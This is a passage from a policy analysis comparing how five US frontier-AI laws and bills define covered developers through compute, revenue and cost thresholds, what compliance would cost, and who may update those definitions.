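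Curl's practical objection applies to any law that adds one company's compute to another's. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used for Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could calculate the total. Curl suggests counting the combined compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in AI development. That would exempt Airbnb and the university but still cover a software company that builds its main product on someone else's model. Someone would have to decide what counts as substantial, but that seems easier than finding out how much compute Alibaba used.

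### Covered on paper

Four of the five laws and bills cover the foreign developer, but forcing it to comply would be hard because it has no American office to inspect and may have no American assets to seize. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect only when officials serve it on the developer. It binds other people only if they know about it and act together with the developer. A university running its own copy probably isn't acting together with the developer, so the order could apply to the model and still stop hardly any of the Americans who use it.

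Officials would have more power over American cloud companies that host the model for customers. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a host that earns at least $500 million a year from the model, because it applies to companies that operate a system and sell access to it. S. 2938 might cover a host as an owner. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and, for the most part, S. 5616 place their duties on whoever trained the model, which is the company American officials have the least power over.

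### The laboratory and the price of a wider net

At $2 per chip-hour, none of the five covers the laboratory, although its model is among the best in the world. This example would have seemed far-fetched before Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to covering the laboratory. Training its model cost about $69 million, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold. If the secretary of homeland security also counted failed runs and experiments, 2.2 × 10^25 operations spent on them would bring the total to $100 million. The laboratory has more than enough revenue to meet the bill's other condition.

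The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get written reasons, a hearing and time limits. The laboratory isn't a frontier developer, so it would have no such protection if the government found another law to use against it.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would bring the laboratory under SB 53 and three of the federal bills. It would not change the results for the start-up under the AI Kill Switch Act or the university under S. 5616, because those depend on the bills' wording. The level of the threshold explains only one of the five cases in this small sample, although much of the argument over the bills is about that level.

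A lower threshold would also cover developers whose models are harmless, and how much that matters depends on the duty. Take a disaster that costs $1 billion, the amount of damage at which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act start to call a risk catastrophic. A duty is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of such a disaster by at least:

cost of the duty ÷ cost of the disaster

For a report that costs $50,000, the answer is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. For an audit that costs $3 million, it is 0.3%, or about one in 333. If the two were equally effective, legislators could justify requiring reports on models one-sixtieth as risky as those that would justify an audit. The real ratio is smaller than 60 because an audit should prevent more than a report, which prevents nothing unless an official reads it and acts. A worse disaster would justify both duties at much lower odds.

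### How many models, and what compliance costs

A threshold of 10^26 covered hardly any models when it entered US policy. By June 2025, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered more than 30 publicly announced models, according to a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Epoch AI relied on what developers had disclosed and estimated the rest.

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published a forecast that projected how much compute the industry would use for training and divided it among models in line with past patterns. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% ranges). On these figures, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of covered models.

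Both counts depend on outsiders' estimates of compute, which Kaplan's disclosure suggests may be too high. If other companies are also training strong models with less than 10^26 operations, more models would fall between 10^25 and 10^26, so the gap between the two counts could be wider than Kumar and Manning expected.

There will be fewer developers than models. If each developer had five models over the threshold, 148 models would come from about 30 developers and 306 from about 61. An agency could supervise 30 companies with a modest staff. It would need more people to read a safety framework from each of 61, but 61 is still few compared with the thousands of banks that federal agencies examine.

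Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, they expected it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with little growth, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. But if one company used 5 × 10^27 operations in a training run, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and the law would stop covering models below it even though they were no safer than before.

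Compliance costs are harder to estimate. The Commerce Department estimated that its reporting rule would take each of 15 companies about 333 hours a year, but that covers only answering a survey. The FRONTIER Act requires much more of larger developers, so any estimate of their costs has to rest on assumptions. If a company in the middle tier employs ten people on compliance at $300,000 each and pays its auditor $1 million, it spends $4 million a year. The smallest spender in that tier spends about $333 million a year on AI development, so compliance would add about 1.2%. If a company in the top tier spends $25 million a year on 50 staff and a licensed verifier, compliance would add about 0.75% for the smallest spender there, which spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI development.

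Even if the true costs are three times these guesses, they would not stop anyone from training a frontier model. A start-up may have more trouble with the schedule, because after the bill's first year, a developer that enters the middle tier has 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor. A company that has just raised its first billion dollars may not have anyone who has written such a framework.

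Complying with the lowest tier costs very little, and SB 53 even lets a developer satisfy the equivalent duty with a document it publishes anyway. The burden is out of proportion only when a law covers a developer like the university, because even a $50,000 report would cost 36 times as much as the university's training run.

### Who can change the definition

Any of these definitions may turn out wrong within a couple of years, and the five differ greatly in who may correct them.

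| | Who proposes a change | Who decides | Direction | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California Department of Technology | California legislature | Up or down | Yearly report |
| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary of commerce | The same official | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | The same official | Up or down | Yearly |
| S. 5616 | Secretary of commerce | Congress | Up or down | At least every two years |
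| S. 2938 | Secretary of energy | Congress, with the president's signature | Up or down | No schedule |

S. 2938 lets the secretary of energy write a new definition, which takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the president, and the bill provides no faster procedure, so a minority of senators could block the change. Under S. 5616, the secretary of commerce would only recommend changes, "if any", to Congress. The recommendations should be based on how far models can pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, so the secretary could advise Congress to drop compute altogether. Congress usually does not act on AI bills, and under either of these the old threshold stays in force unless it does.

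According to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Amendments replaced this power with a yearly report by the Department of Technology. Curl writes that the department can update the definition, but the law only allows it to recommend that the legislature do so.

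The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These factors all favor compute over capability tests. But the law also calls for a definition that fits "foundation models at the frontier", and the department would struggle to call the 10^26 threshold accurate if it took Kaplan's disclosure seriously.

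The department must also align its recommendation with any definition in federal law, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and a federal official later raised the threshold to 10^27, the department would be under pressure to recommend the same for California. The legislature could refuse, although federal law might already have displaced much of SB 53.

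In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. The yearly review is a poor way to detect such risks, because the department's task is to keep the definitions aimed at the frontier, which leaves out older models that are still dangerous. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from Reason Foundation, the libertarian group that publishes Reason magazine, praises the law's clear scope but says its definition of a frontier model could be improved.

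The AI Kill Switch Act gives officials by far the most freedom. The bill lists what the secretary of homeland security must consider when updating its definitions, including the burden on small businesses, what the technology can do, and how the developer makes its parameters available, but it doesn't say how far the definitions may change. A secretary could drop the revenue test, which would cover the laboratory, or raise the cost test until almost nobody was covered. Only the exemption for personal, academic and noncommercial use is fixed.

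Annual changes would also be hard to carry out. A federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them before it can finalize the rule, and the first update would be due only 90 days after enactment. A company could begin a long training run under one definition and end it under another. But the bill has an influential sponsor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that Lieu, newly elected to chair the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

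### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary of commerce to set each threshold at the level that best includes developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and best excludes others. The official must take account of progress in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold because it lets more harmless developers reach 10^26 operations, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they let dangerous models stay below it. But the bill lets the official only raise the threshold, and the review every two years covers only "whether an increase is warranted".

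There are reasonable arguments for letting an official narrow the law's coverage but not widen it. An agency that can widen its own authority may be tempted to, and small companies can't afford to fight it in court. Under a one-way rule, a start-up planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations for 2028 can tell its investors that only a new act of Congress would bring it under the law. Arguably, elected legislators should also decide whether to impose heavy penalties on a new group of companies, while an official can safely be trusted to exempt some of them. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the official's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

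The one-way rule protects the wrong companies, because the laboratory, with $1 billion in yearly revenue, gains far more from it than any small firm does. The bill's money thresholds already keep small developers out of the costlier tiers. If the compute threshold fell to 10^25, a small developer would take on only the lowest tier's reporting duties and the risk of an emergency order.

The rule could even delay relief for harmless developers. The bill grants only a power to increase the threshold, so it is unclear whether an official who raised it to 10^27 could later return it to 10^26. An official who might not be able to undo a mistake has good reason to delay the change. If the bill also allowed decreases, the official could raise the threshold and reverse the decision if it proved wrong.

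As training methods improve, a given capability will need less compute each year, so the threshold will need to be lowered, which the one-way rule prevents. Congress could still make that correction. The states would have more room to make it under Trahan's later revision than under the July version, so the revision makes the one-way rule less harmful.

### Four tests and some other tools

Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, anticipated much of this while California was preparing its report on frontier policy. In comments written in their own names, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They expect any fixed threshold to become obsolete by default and note that the final draft of SB 1047 allowed its definitions to be updated only for inflation.

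Besides how early and how easily someone can measure any threshold, they propose asking whether it tracks the risk, whether it is hard to avoid, whether companies can tell if they are covered, and whether it will stay accurate or at least be easy to change.

When assessing how well compute tracks risk in April 2025, they judged that it was strongly related to advanced capabilities and that bigger models were generally better. Exceptions like the laboratory's model have since become more common. The AI Kill Switch Act tracks risk no better, because the money a model earns is a poor indicator of what it can do.

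The conditions that bills add to compute thresholds are easier to avoid than the thresholds themselves. A company can stay outside the AI Kill Switch Act by charging nothing, and perhaps outside S. 5616 by keeping its model in-house, without weakening the model. Arnold and Bernardo considered training compute hard to get around, though they already saw distilled models as a real difficulty. Improved training methods have since made compute thresholds easier to avoid.

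Compute is still a clear measure. Developers can usually tell which side of the line they are on, since training runs tend to differ by large factors. The large company, at three times the threshold, knows it is over the line. The laboratory is at half the threshold, and because outsiders' estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a regulator without access to its records might not be sure it is under. The phrase "substantially modifies" in S. 2938 is much less clear than any numerical threshold.

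They concede that a compute threshold adapts less naturally than a test of risk or capability, so its flexibility depends on the clause for changing it. The FRONTIER Act is the least flexible because its threshold can move only one way. The AI Kill Switch Act allows plenty of flexibility with hardly any limits. Legislators write one-way rules because they fear that kind of flexibility.

Legislators worry about updates that multiply the number of regulated models a hundredfold or more. Arnold and Bernardo suggest addressing this with a purpose clause that limits how far an update may go. A law might allow officials to extend coverage only to the most advanced models in some field, or to models that substantially increase a named risk. In the FRONTIER Act, such a clause could let the under secretary lower the threshold to 10^25, but no further, after finding that models below 10^26 match covered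 ones on tests of dangerous capabilities. Companies would still get the 180 days' notice already in the bill. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would only about double the number of regulated models.

They also advise lawmakers to stop relying on one threshold for every purpose. Like Heim and Koessler, they see compute as a first filter and recommend pairing it with tests of capability. Tiers can place lighter requirements on smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act's do. A middle tier based on spending alone would work better than the bill's, because it would include the start-up.

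Exemptions can deal with cases that no threshold handles well. An agency could lift some duties for a model after months of use without harm, or once hardly anyone still runs it. The law would have to specify who grants an exemption, on what evidence and for how long. For the university, the simplest exemption would automatically cover anyone whose own training used less than, say, 10^24 operations.

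Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals for far less than $1,400, so a small amount of compute doesn't prove that a modified model is harmless. Arnold and Bernardo would combine duplicate paperwork for similar models but might extend rules against specific dangers to modified and distilled versions. Under that approach, the university would file nothing, because the original developer has already reported on the model. If the university published a version with the safeguards removed, a restriction on the original would still apply to that version.
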